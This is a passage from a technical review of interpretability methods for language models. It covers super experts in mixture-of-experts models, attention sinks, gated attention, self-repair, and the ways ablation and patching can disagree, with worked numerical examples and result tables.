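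How often the router picks an expert does not show whether it is a super expert. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, found that the router in a later version of the same model sent each super expert between 0.1 and 1.3 times as many tokens as the average expert. They adapted the model to label online comments by adding learned vectors to the prompt, then deleted the least-used half of the experts in each layer. In one adapted version, this deleted all three super experts, and the model produced no readable answers. When they deleted the same number of experts but kept those three, the model's F1 score was 0.803, close to the intact version's 0.816. Losing super experts might also explain why pruning by usage did so much damage to Qwen3-Coder-480B, but Lasby and colleagues did not test this.

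Some models depend less heavily on super experts. Aleksandrov and colleagues identified two in gpt-oss-20b. Removing both never lowered any version's F1 score by more than about 0.06, and it slightly raised the unadapted model's score.

Engmann and colleagues' audit would probably have missed super experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, in layers 3 and 4, but the audit covered only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26. Testing layers 3 and 4 might not have helped, because the audit measured the loss at the position where it removed the expert. A super expert acts mainly on the first token, and the damage from removing it appears at later tokens, which can no longer use the first token as an attention sink.

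An expert can also affect later routing. Li and colleagues split router scores in OLMoE into contributions from earlier parts of the network and found that two experts, in layers 1 and 4, had an unusually strong influence on later routers. They did not remove these experts, so it is unclear how much the output depends on this influence.

### When routing changes between inputs

In *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) tested whether a difference in routing between two runs of the same model is a sign that the new choice of experts changed the answer. They ran each model on the same questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. The example changes both the gate values and the vectors that the experts receive, so a difference in the experts' combined output has two causes.

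To separate them, let g and h be the gate values and the token's vector without the example, and g′ and h′ the same quantities with it. The change in the routed output is

Σ gᵢ′Eᵢ(h′) − Σ gᵢEᵢ(h) = Σ (gᵢ′ − gᵢ)Eᵢ(h) + Σ gᵢ′(Eᵢ(h′) − Eᵢ(h)).

The first sum on the right is the gate part, which changes the gate values but keeps the experts' original outputs. The second is the content part, which uses the new gate values and changes the outputs.

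Suppose two experts have gate values of 0.7 and 0.3 and outputs of 2 and 3, for a weighted total of 2.3. Adding the example changes the gate values to 0.4 and 0.6 and the outputs to 4 and 3, for a weighted total of 3.4. The gate part is −0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.3, and the content part is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. They add up to the total change of 1.1.

The split depends on which outputs the gate part uses. With the new outputs, 4 and 3, the gate part would be −0.3 and the content part 1.4. In the models Caruzzo and colleagues studied, the two versions of the gate part were nearly equal in length but often pointed in noticeably different directions. Claims about the gate part's direction therefore apply only to the chosen version.

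### How far the gate part reaches

Caruzzo and colleagues measured the gate part in seven models, on 200 medical and 200 maths questions. It was 8.5% to 13.9% as large as the MoE block's output, but only 1.9% to 6.1% as large as the residual stream the block adds to. The two percentages can rank models differently. On the medical questions, Qwen3-30B had the largest gate part relative to the block's output (13.3%) and the smallest relative to the residual stream (1.9%), because its MoE blocks add comparatively little to the stream.

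In a model assembled from four separately trained networks, the gate part made up only 1.1% to 1.4% of the block's output, even though the gate values changed by ordinary amounts. The four experts descend from the same original network and probably give similar outputs, so shifting weight between them makes little difference, as with the overlapping sources discussed earlier.

Shared experts help keep routing stable. When Caruzzo and colleagues switched them off in two models, the gate part grew by 57% in one and 69% in the other. The two runs' choices of experts had become more different.

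### Comparing the gate part with noise

Caruzzo and colleagues tested whether the gate part affects behaviour by injecting it at every MoE block in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B. This changed the model's most likely next token in 3.1% to 4.0% of cases, which is 40% to 45% as often as adding the worked example did.

They then injected random vectors of the same length. These changed 58% to 74% as many tokens as the gate part did, so more than half of its effect could have come from any disturbance of that size. The content part was far more specific. Its effect was 5.6 to 80 times that of random vectors of its own length, compared with 1.54 to 2.05 times for the gate part. (The last two figures are higher than 58% to 74% would imply, so they probably come from a different measure of the output.)

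A change in routing is therefore weak evidence about why an answer changed. The new gate values may have had little effect on the residual stream, and most of that effect may have been a generic disturbance. Routing can still matter, since the gate part changed some tokens and random vectors did not account for all of those changes. The experiment measured only next tokens, not the quality of complete answers. The models with the largest gate parts relative to the residual stream did not consistently show the largest changes in behaviour, so a relatively small gate part does not guarantee a small effect.

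The same control would be useful in expert ablation. Removing an expert with a high gate value usually shifts the residual stream further than removing one with a low value. The one effect that Engmann and colleagues accepted, in OLMoE's last layer, could therefore reflect the size of the shift rather than the information the expert supplied. Adding random vectors of the same length as the shifts, at the same tokens, would help distinguish these explanations.

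## Attention sinks: large weights on tokens that carry little

Many language models give most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 78% of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 405B gave this token an average weight above 0.8. Removing such an attention sink can severely degrade a model's output or barely change it, and neither outcome shows whether the sink held any information.

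### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Softmax weights always sum to one, so an attention head must distribute its full weight over some set of tokens. Many heads are specialised and have nothing useful to add at most tokens. If such a head spread its weight over ordinary tokens, it would add a blend of their contents to the residual stream. It adds much less if most of its weight goes to an attention sink, a token with a very short value vector. If the sink takes 95% of the weight, the head adds only about a twentieth of what it would add without the sink.

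Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply; otherwise it attends to the start marker, a fixed token that opens every text. In their example, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and very little change otherwise.

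The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, as Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Barbero and colleagues add that training would favour sinks because they limit how much attention layers mix information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors alike. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare, the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B changed much more if the start marker was missing.

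The training objective also affects attention sinks. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained networks of about one million parameters to look up a value in a sequence. Networks that also had to predict every next token gave 31.6% of their attention to the first token, compared with 4.9% for networks that only had to give the final answer. The first figure ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across training runs, but even the lowest was higher than in any of the three runs that required only the final answer. This fits the idea that sinks form when heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing to read.

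### What else a sink might do

Rizwan and colleagues also describe a rival account, in which the model uses a sink to store information that it retrieves later. They note that both accounts predict the same measurable pattern, so a map of the weights is not enough to distinguish them.

In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself. If every text opens with the same start marker, the marker's vectors are the same for every text and cannot store anything about what follows. This rules out part of the rival account for the first token. The marker could still supply a constant vector, which later layers might use to recognise tokens that attended to it. A sink further along, such as a line break or an image token, could store information about the tokens before it.

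Changing the sink's value while keeping its weight can distinguish between these possibilities. The table gives the expected results for a sink with a large weight.

| Intervention | Sink adds nothing | Sink adds a constant the model needs | Sink holds information about this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weight, insert zeros | Little change | Damage | Damage |
| Keep the weight, insert the sink's value from another input | Little change | Little change | Damage |
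| Keep the weight, insert an ordinary token's value | Damage | Damage | Damage |
| Remove the sink and renormalise | Damage | Damage | Damage |

Removal alone, the usual test, is therefore the least informative. In the robot model π0.5, blocking the start marker and a line break did more damage than blocking the instruction, but that result could fit any of the three columns.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) applied these tests to a network trained on a synthetic task. At tokens that the network had to leave unchanged, 99.3% of the attention went to a sink in first position. The task error was 0.019 whether the experimenters replaced the sink's value with zeros or with a sink value from another input, but it rose to 0.500 when they used an ordinary token's value. Removing the sink and renormalising the remaining weights also disrupted the tokens that used it. The network therefore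 needed this sink even though it added nothing. A sink in a large language model may do more, since this task was designed to require inaction.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) likewise separates changes to a sink's weight from changes to its value, and reduces the weight gradually. Adding log η to the sink's score multiplies its weight by η before renormalisation. With η = 0.5, a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.67 and the other weights each grow by two thirds. Trying several values of η can show whether damage builds up steadily or appears only when the sink's weight is close to zero.

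### When losing the first tokens breaks a model

Xiao and colleagues wanted language models to process texts much longer than their KV caches could hold. A simple method keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, but it fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. Xiao and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
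|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Dropping the first four tokens raised the average loss by 6.86, while replacing them with line breaks raised it by only 0.04. The book's opening words evidently mattered very little, but the model needed some tokens in those positions. Xiao and colleagues built on this result with StreamingLLM, a method that keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones.

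"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" attributes to the softmax the collapse that occurs when the first tokens are dropped. Beyond its first two layers, Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the first token. Dropping a sink like this removes most of the softmax's denominator. If the sink had 95% of the weight, the other weights would become 20 times as large, and heads that had been adding almost nothing would add the other tokens' content at full strength.

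Another comparison in the paper supports this explanation. If the model recomputes the keys and values from only the recent tokens at every step, it has no access to the start of the book, but its perplexity is close to StreamingLLM's. The missing text therefore cannot explain the collapse. Presumably, the first token in the window can become the new sink.

Models vary greatly in how much they depend on the first tokens. Without them, perplexity rose from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B, from 15.0 to 460 in MPT-7B, and from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B.

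Barbero and colleagues show that training can determine which token a model depends on. They trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a start marker fixed in first position. When they removed the marker at test time from models trained with it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, and the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 91% to almost zero. In models trained without a fixed marker, adding or omitting one barely changed the loss (2.69 and 2.70), because the sink formed on whichever token came first.

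The fixed marker was the same for every text, so it held no information about the input, but removing it still raised the loss by 4.87. This is the clearest case of a model needing an uninformative source.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained a 160-million-parameter model with a learned token reserved as a sink. Its perplexity was 18.01 with that token and 1,235 without it. An ordinary model of the same size had a perplexity of 18.05 with four initial tokens and 27.87 with none. The reserved token let the model work with a single sink, but removing that sink increased perplexity far more than removing the initial tokens did in the ordinary model.

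### Sinks among image tokens

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that some image tokens in vision-language models, mostly those in the background, receive a lot of attention whatever the question. These tokens have extreme values in the same few coordinates as the start marker, which suggests they become sinks in a similar way.

When Kang and colleagues blocked the text from attending to these sinks, performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. Random tokens normally hold much less weight than sinks, so the two sets were not matched in routing mass. This mismatch should have made blocking the random tokens less harmful, which strengthens the result. The sinks' weighted value vectors were also much shorter than those of other image tokens.

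Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for the cause of image sinks in the tokens' keys. In seven of the ten models they studied, image sinks held a substantial share of the attention within the image, and their keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that received the most attention. When the researchers gave the text sink's key to random image tokens in four of these models, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image.

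They removed the sinks by shifting each sink's key along this direction to the typical position for an image token, leaving the sink's value unchanged. The table shows the results on V\*, a test of small details in large images. Contribution is the length of the sinks' weighted values relative to the attention output, and KL compares the model's predictions for the first token of its answer.

| Model | Sinks' share of attention within the image | Sinks' contribution | Text sink's share of attention, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | KL |
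|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 57%, 67% | 73%, 73% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 54%, 68% | 73%, 73% | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 44%, 65% | 71%, 68% | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 40%, 51% | 50%, 50% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% | – | 68%, 65% | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 100% | – | 44%, 44% | 0.031 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 107% | – | 39%, 36% | 0.132 |

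In the first four models, every layer can attend to the whole text. The weight freed from the image sinks returned to the text sink, and the answers barely changed. The image sinks therefore seem to have served the same function as the text sink, which could replace them.

The image sinks' shares of attention are not directly comparable with their contributions, because the shares count only attention within the image, whereas the contributions are relative to the output from all tokens. The text sink takes much of the total attention, so the image sinks' share of that total must be well below 29% to 77%. Their value vectors are better evidence that they add little, since these are less than a tenth as long as the median image token's. Removing the image sinks' contribution also barely changed the output vector's direction (the cosine similarity was at least 0.98).

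The text sink in these models still contributes to the attention output, since its weighted value is 38% to 66% as long as the whole output vector. The sink is the first token in all four models, so it cannot hold information about the image or the question, but later layers may need the constant vector it adds. Setting its value to zero while keeping its weight would test this.

Gemma-4 is different because most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and in those layers the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. Its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the attention output. A token's contribution to that output can exceed 100% because other tokens partly cancel it. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Much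 of the rest went to text before the image.

They conclude that Gemma-4 uses information from its image sinks. The contributions are better evidence for this than the KL of 0.53, because the key edit did not work properly in Gemma-4. In Gemma-4-12B, it reduced the largest share of attention on a single image token only from 15% to 13%. Fewer than half of the tokens it selected in Gemma-4 were sinks, so some of the change in the output could have come from editing other tokens.

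### Separating lost content from misplaced weight

Before removing a heavily weighted source, an experimenter should check whether its value vector is short compared with those of other sources, and whether the vector changes between inputs. A short or constant vector suggests a sink. After removing the source, the experimenter should record the weights again to see which other sources gained weight.

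Where the weight goes can matter more than removing it. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the weight on all sinks, including text sinks, to the other image tokens. When they did this in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could not produce answers and scored zero on three tests. When they changed only the heads that already focused on relevant parts of the image, scores rose slightly.

Zhang and colleagues moved only the image sinks' weight to other image tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same in both models they tested, even when they did this in every head. But the KL was 0.01 to 0.09, well above the 0.001 to 0.004 of the key edit, which let the weight return to the text sink. The studies used different models, but together they suggest that LLaVA failed because its text sinks had lost weight.

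An edit can also create a new sink. In Qwen3-VL-2B, moving the keys concentrated attention in layer 2 at almost 1,000 times the uniform level and lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%. When Zhang and colleagues left the first quarter of the layers unedited, accuracy was 65%, about the same as in a second run of the normal model (66%).

The most useful check is to compare removing the weight with moving it to another token. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They either blocked the text from attending to any image token or moved all of that attention to one randomly chosen image token. The table gives accuracy on GQA, the test of questions about scenes.

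| Layers changed | Normal model | Image tokens blocked | Weight merged onto one image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 61.95 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 61.95 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| Middle layers | 61.95 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

In the first two layers, the model needed somewhere to put its weight, not the picture's content, since a single image token was enough to prevent all of the damage from blocking. Blocking alone would suggest instead that the text takes in information from the image in these layers. In the middle layers, merging did not help, as expected if the text needs information from particular image tokens. It did slightly more harm than blocking, perhaps because one arbitrary part of the picture entered at full strength.

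Most of the damage in the early layers came from layer 1. Across four tests and two sizes of LLaVA, blocking the image tokens there lowered the average score from 72.6 to 65.2, but blocking them in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1. Fan and colleagues found that tokens in the system prompt could serve as sinks in those later layers. The small drop there shows that another sink was available, not that the image tokens had no role.

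### What gated attention changes

Some newer models let a head add almost nothing without using a sink. They multiply the head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the reading token's vector:

o = g ⊙ Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the gate leaves the softmax as it is and controls only how strongly each head contributes. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), adding a gate reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer, it fell from 83% to 4%.

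Several current models use such gates. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 has them in the quarter of its layers that use full attention. Rizwan and colleagues describe similar gates in the 24 layers of Kimi K3 that attend to the whole text.

A gate removes the need for a sink only if the network learns to close the gate. In the small networks that Rizwan and colleagues trained, the average gate value was 0.686, and first-token attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between training runs. They cite an average gate value of 0.116 for the much larger model in which gating worked. An experimenter should therefore measure both the gate and the sink in the model being tested.

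With a gate, the attention weight is no longer a source's full coefficient in the mixture. If the gate is 0.05, a source with a weight of 0.6 has a coefficient of only 0.03. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out that the gate can differ by token and by coordinate, so a single number may not describe how much of a source gets through. An idle head with a closed gate can also put its weight on ordinary words without adding much of their content. Its attention map may then look more meaningful than one dominated by a sink, even though the head contributes just as little.

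Gates also change the effect of renormalising. If the gate depends only on the reading token's vector, cutting a source in the same layer doesn't change the gate, so a nearly closed gate limits the damage from rescaling. Other models add a learned constant to the softmax's denominator, which acts like a sink whose value vector is zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying ordinary attention by a gate that depends on the attention scores. Cutting a source changes those scores and therefore the gate.

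Suppose two tokens have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2, and the learned constant takes the remaining 0.2. A model with a separate gate could produce the same mixture with attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a gate of 0.8. If the experimenter masks the first token, the second token's coefficient rises to 0.5 in the model with the constant and to 0.8 in the model with the gate, although the two models gave identical outputs before the masking.

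## When cutting a source changes nothing, and what a successful cut leaves unknown

If removing a source leaves the output unchanged, the network may not use that source. Or it may have a duplicate that is enough by itself, or later layers may change their output to make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. We can't distinguish these cases with a single cut.

### Sources that can replace each other

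Suppose the mixture is a single number and the network answers correctly whenever that number exceeds 0.3. Sources A and B each have a weight of 0.4 and a content of 1. Source C has a weight of 0.2 and a content of 0.

| Removed | Mixture when zeroed | Mixture when renormalised | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | Correct |
| A | 0.4 | 0.67 | Correct |
| B | 0.4 | 0.67 | Correct |
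| C | 0.8 | 1.0 | Correct |
| A and C | 0.4 | 1.0 | Correct |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

The network needs either A or B, so it still works when one of them is removed but fails when both are. If an experimenter removed one source at a time and counted correct answers, all three would look equally unnecessary, although only C contributes nothing. A graded measure would help, because zeroing A halves the mixture while zeroing C leaves it unchanged. Renormalising after zeroing A hides part of that difference by raising B's weight to 0.67.

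In a modified example, B also contains 0, and a later layer uses information from elsewhere to add 0.4 whenever the mixture falls below 0.3. The normal mixture is 0.4. Removing A lowers it to 0, but the later layer then adds 0.4 and keeps the answer correct, an effect called self-repair. Unlike a duplicate, the later layer adds nothing in the normal run, so removing only its contribution would have no effect.

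Two further tests can distinguish the cases. One repeats the cut while holding the later layers' outputs at their values from the normal run. The other cuts both the source and its suspected substitute.

| Source | Cut alone | Cut alone, later layers frozen | Cut with its substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | No change | No change | Same as cutting the other source alone |
| Duplicated | No change | No change | Failure |
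| Repaired | No change | Failure | Failure |

The frozen test detects only a source's direct effect on the output. If the source acts through later layers, freezing those layers blocks its effect and makes the source look unused.

Testing every pair soon requires many tests, since 30 sources make 435 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses fewer by first removing the components known to matter and then looking for others that matter only in their absence. With one known source out of 30, this takes 29 further cuts. In the example with A and B, however, cutting either source alone doesn't change the answer, so the experimenter can't tell which to remove first. It would then be better to start by cutting a broad family of sources and, if the network fails, restore them one at a time.

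Duplication may explain some of the missing effects described earlier. Two candidates are the previous block in Javadov's network and the experts that OLMoE could lose in one layer but not in every layer.

### How later layers compensate

The best-known early study of self-repair is *The Hydra Effect* by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023). They tested a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with the same layer's output from other prompts.

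They compared a layer's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score of the most likely next token, with its total effect, which is how much that score changes when the layer is replaced and everything downstream is recomputed. In most layers and on most prompts, the direct effect was larger. This is unexpected because a cut can also disrupt later layers, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large.

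The later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was removed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that adds 2 points lowers the score by only about 0.6.

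At layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete. McGrath and colleagues also ruled out dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, as a proposed cause, because this model was trained without it.

When a later layer offsets part of a cut, the drop in score may or may not understate what the source contributed. Suppose a source adds 1 to a score and a later layer always subtracts 70% of whatever the source adds. Removing the source lowers the score by 0.3, which is its net contribution, so the direct effect of 1 overstates its role. If the later layer instead adds 0.7 only when the source is missing, removing the source also lowers the score by 0.3, even though the source supplied the full 1 in the normal run. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases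 by measuring the later layer's contribution in the normal run, which is −0.7 in the first and 0 in the second.

McGrath and colleagues call the first pattern erasure. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less. Much of the gap at that layer may therefore not be a hidden contribution.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of single attention heads in Pythia-1B with their output on unrelated text. They tested each head on a million tokens of ordinary text from the model's training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If replacing a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

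In several model families, the network compensated for the removal of many later-layer attention heads, an effect called self-repair. This compensation was usually incomplete and varied a great deal between tokens. Sometimes the network overcorrected, and the correct token's score rose when the head was removed. An average effect near zero can therefore result from large losses on some inputs and gains on others.

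Some of the self-repair needs no backup at all. Before a model computes its final scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. If k is the stream's original size divided by its size after the cut, the correct token's score changes by

(k − 1) × original score + k × change in direct effect.

If the original score is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and k = 1.02, then the first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. By a rough measure, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.

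Rescaling also enlarges the scores of wrong answers, which is a reason to measure the margin between the right answer and a rival. Suppose the right answer scores 15 before the cut, and a rival that the head does not affect scores 14. After the cut, they score 14.79 and 14.28. The margin falls from 1 to 0.51, and this drop reflects nearly all of the head's effect.

The choice of replacement also matters. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the stream shrank on 91% when the replacement was content from other text, 99% when it was average content and 100% when it was zeros. Rushing and Nanda advise against inserting zeros and suggest freezing the rescaling factor during the cut.

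They also traced part of the self-repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens tested, so there may be no fixed set of backup neurons to remove.

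*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that replacing content with zeros, an average or content from another input applies different doses of the same intervention, and that the data determine the size of each dose. It also argues that studies have found compensating components only in late layers because the usual measure of direct effects becomes less reliable further from the output. Lowering a routing weight in steps, as researchers have done with attention sinks, would let an experimenter control the dose.

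### When a patch changes the answer and an ablation does not

Patching and ablation can disagree even when no other component compensates for the ablated one. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in which several components each add a term to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Patching a component from one input into another changes the score by the difference between its terms on the two inputs. Ablating it removes its whole term on the input being tested. The two methods can therefore disagree when the difference is large and the term is small, or the reverse.

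For example, a score could be the sum of a constant of 0.5 and what three components add. On the tested input, each component adds −0.5, so the score is −1. On the other input, each adds 1, so the score is 3.5.

| Change on the tested input | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Original |
| Patch any one component | 0.5 | Flipped |
| Ablate any one component | −0.5 | Original |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | Flipped |

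Patching any one of these components flips the decision, even though ablating any one of them does not. An experimenter might mistake this difference for self-repair, but the components never respond to one another. Conversely, if a component adds −2 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it can flip the decision.

Khemais found a similar disagreement between patching and ablation in a small trained transformer. Patching the output of the first MLP sublayer changed the answer in 85% of test pairs, and typically moved the score by slightly more than the difference between the two inputs' scores. But when Khemais ablated the weights feeding the same site, 57% of the answers stayed correct.

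The theory also covers cases where a cut seems to change nothing because of the test inputs chosen. The trained networks look up values in a list, and a marker shows whether the key in the question is written plainly or in code. If an experimenter removes the components that distinguish the two formats, the network may treat both the same way. It will then still answer one format correctly, so a test that uses only that format will show no effect. Khemais calls this conditional collapse.

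One network still answered 96.3% of coded questions correctly after a single direction was removed from one attention head's output. But on plain questions, it decoded keys that needed no decoding and gave the resulting wrong answer 93% of the time. An experimenter who used only coded questions would have concluded that the head hardly mattered. After a further cut to the same layer's MLP, the network answered 99.7% of plain questions correctly but read 97.7% of coded keys as if they were plain.

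The simplified theory rules out such a reversal when its conditions hold for both cuts, so the conditions must have failed for at least one of them. Khemais tested input pairs across 39 combinations of components in five networks. For only 10% of the pairs could he confirm the conditions, even in a form that allows small errors, while the predicted collapse occurred in 44.5%. The theory is therefore more useful as a reason to test both formats than for predicting the result of a particular cut.

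### Removing two streams and restoring one

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested for redundancy by cutting two sources together and then restoring one. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, in this case four. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams, writes its output back to all of them, and mixes the streams with one another. The streams are the sources, and the model learns the weights that combine them.

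The researchers ran the model normally, stored the streams, and froze the mixing weights at their values from that run. At one layer, they set two streams to zero and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. They then restored one stream and measured it again. The recovery is

1 − (KL with one stream missing / KL with both missing).

If the KL falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. The table gives averages over layers.

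| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

When streams 1 and 3 are both cut, restoring stream 3 reverses 82.4% of the damage, and restoring stream 1 reverses 66.6%. The damage that remains after restoring one stream is what cutting the other causes by itself. Cutting only stream 1 therefore causes 17.6% of the joint damage, and cutting only stream 3 causes 33.4%, nearly twice as much. Peng and colleagues point out that the two streams hold fairly similar representations, so similarity is a poor guide to how much the model depends on each.

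They conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant because restoring either one recovers most of the loss. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the shift in the scores. If two streams each shift the scores by 1 in the same direction, removing both shifts them by 2 and produces four times the KL of removing one. Restoring either stream then recovers 75% of the loss, even though neither duplicates the other.

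Taking square roots roughly corrects for this. The separate losses then add up to 0.94 of the joint loss for streams 0 and 2, 1.00 for streams 1 and 3, and between 1.04 and 1.12 for the other pairs. Redundancy should bring the total below 1, because either stream can compensate for losing the other, but not when both are cut. Only the total for streams 0 and 2 is below 1, and only slightly. The correction is crude, since it assumes small divergences and uses averages over layers, but it suggests much less redundancy than the recovery figures imply.

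Freezing the mixing weights also prevented later layers from giving more weight to the remaining streams, so the experiment excludes one possible kind of self-repair.

### What the source supplied

Even a cut with a large effect shows only that the output depends on the source. For example, He and Wu's model cannot reliably output the football's location after an experimenter cuts the channel between the module that looks up holders and the one that looks up locations. The first module might be sending the holder's name for the second to look up, or it might be sending a finished answer.

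To distinguish these explanations, He and Wu replace the message with one from another input, chosen so that each explanation predicts a different answer. In the tested input, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football in the kitchen.

| What the second module does with the new message | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
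| Relays the answer from the other input | Kitchen |
| Combines the name "Bill" with its own record of locations | Hospital |

An ordinary patch might use an input in which Bill has the football but everyone is in the same place as before. Relaying and combining would then both give "hospital", so the result would not show which one the network uses.

He and Wu ran the test on four models trained on more data than those described earlier. Without intervention, the models answered 98% of such questions correctly. With the swapped message, they gave the combined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97%), compared with 0.4% without the swap. They gave the other input's answer in 1.0% of cases and kept the original answer in 0.7%.

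This result is less surprising than it looks, because the first module in these models cannot read the location records and so would have had difficulty relaying a finished answer. He and Wu therefore trained four more models in which the first module could read both kinds of record and could have worked out the answer alone. The new models also combined the information, in 1,991 of 2,048 cases.

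### Checking the test on networks with known answers

He and Wu also calibrated the test on small networks whose design fixes where the computation happens. In two of them, the output depends only on the first module's message, so that module has to send the answer. In the other two, the first module sends information about the person and the second does the lookup. All four answered every question correctly with the channel intact and did badly without it. The swap classified them correctly in all 4,096 cases.

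A more demanding comparison used two models with the same architecture. He and Wu randomised the second module's records while training one model, so that only the first module could work out the answer. Both models got at least 511 of 512 questions right, and both failed on most questions when the channel was off. An ordinary patch changed both models' answers to the other input's answer every time. The three-answer swap showed a difference between them. The model trained with randomised records relayed in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined in all 512.

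In another design, one module could read all the records and the output layer could also read the channel. Replacing the message that the modules received changed none of 2,048 answers, and zeroing all their input from the channel left 2,017 correct. But zeroing the channel where the output layer reads it reduced the number of correct answers by 405. One part of a network can barely use a source that is important to another part, so a finding of no effect applies only to the connections that the experimenter cut.

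The routing weight controls how much of the swapped message gets through. In the less extensively trained models, the source normally had more than 95% of the weight. When He and Wu lowered this to 30% during the swap, the swap had 46% to 60% of its full effect. When they lowered it to 1%, the swap had 1% to 3% of its full effect. The weight is therefore a good guide to the strength of a message in this model, but we can't tell from it whether the message is a name or an answer.

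The test is harder to apply to ordinary language models because the experimenter needs to know which vector carries the information. He and Wu tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using a task in which the model generates a name and then looks it up in a table of codes. Swapping an internal vector associated with the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The model copied the other input's answer in 11 cases, up from 5. Most of the change is what we would expect if the model were combining information, but the swap did not produce the combined answer in 57 cases.

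### Two routes in one network

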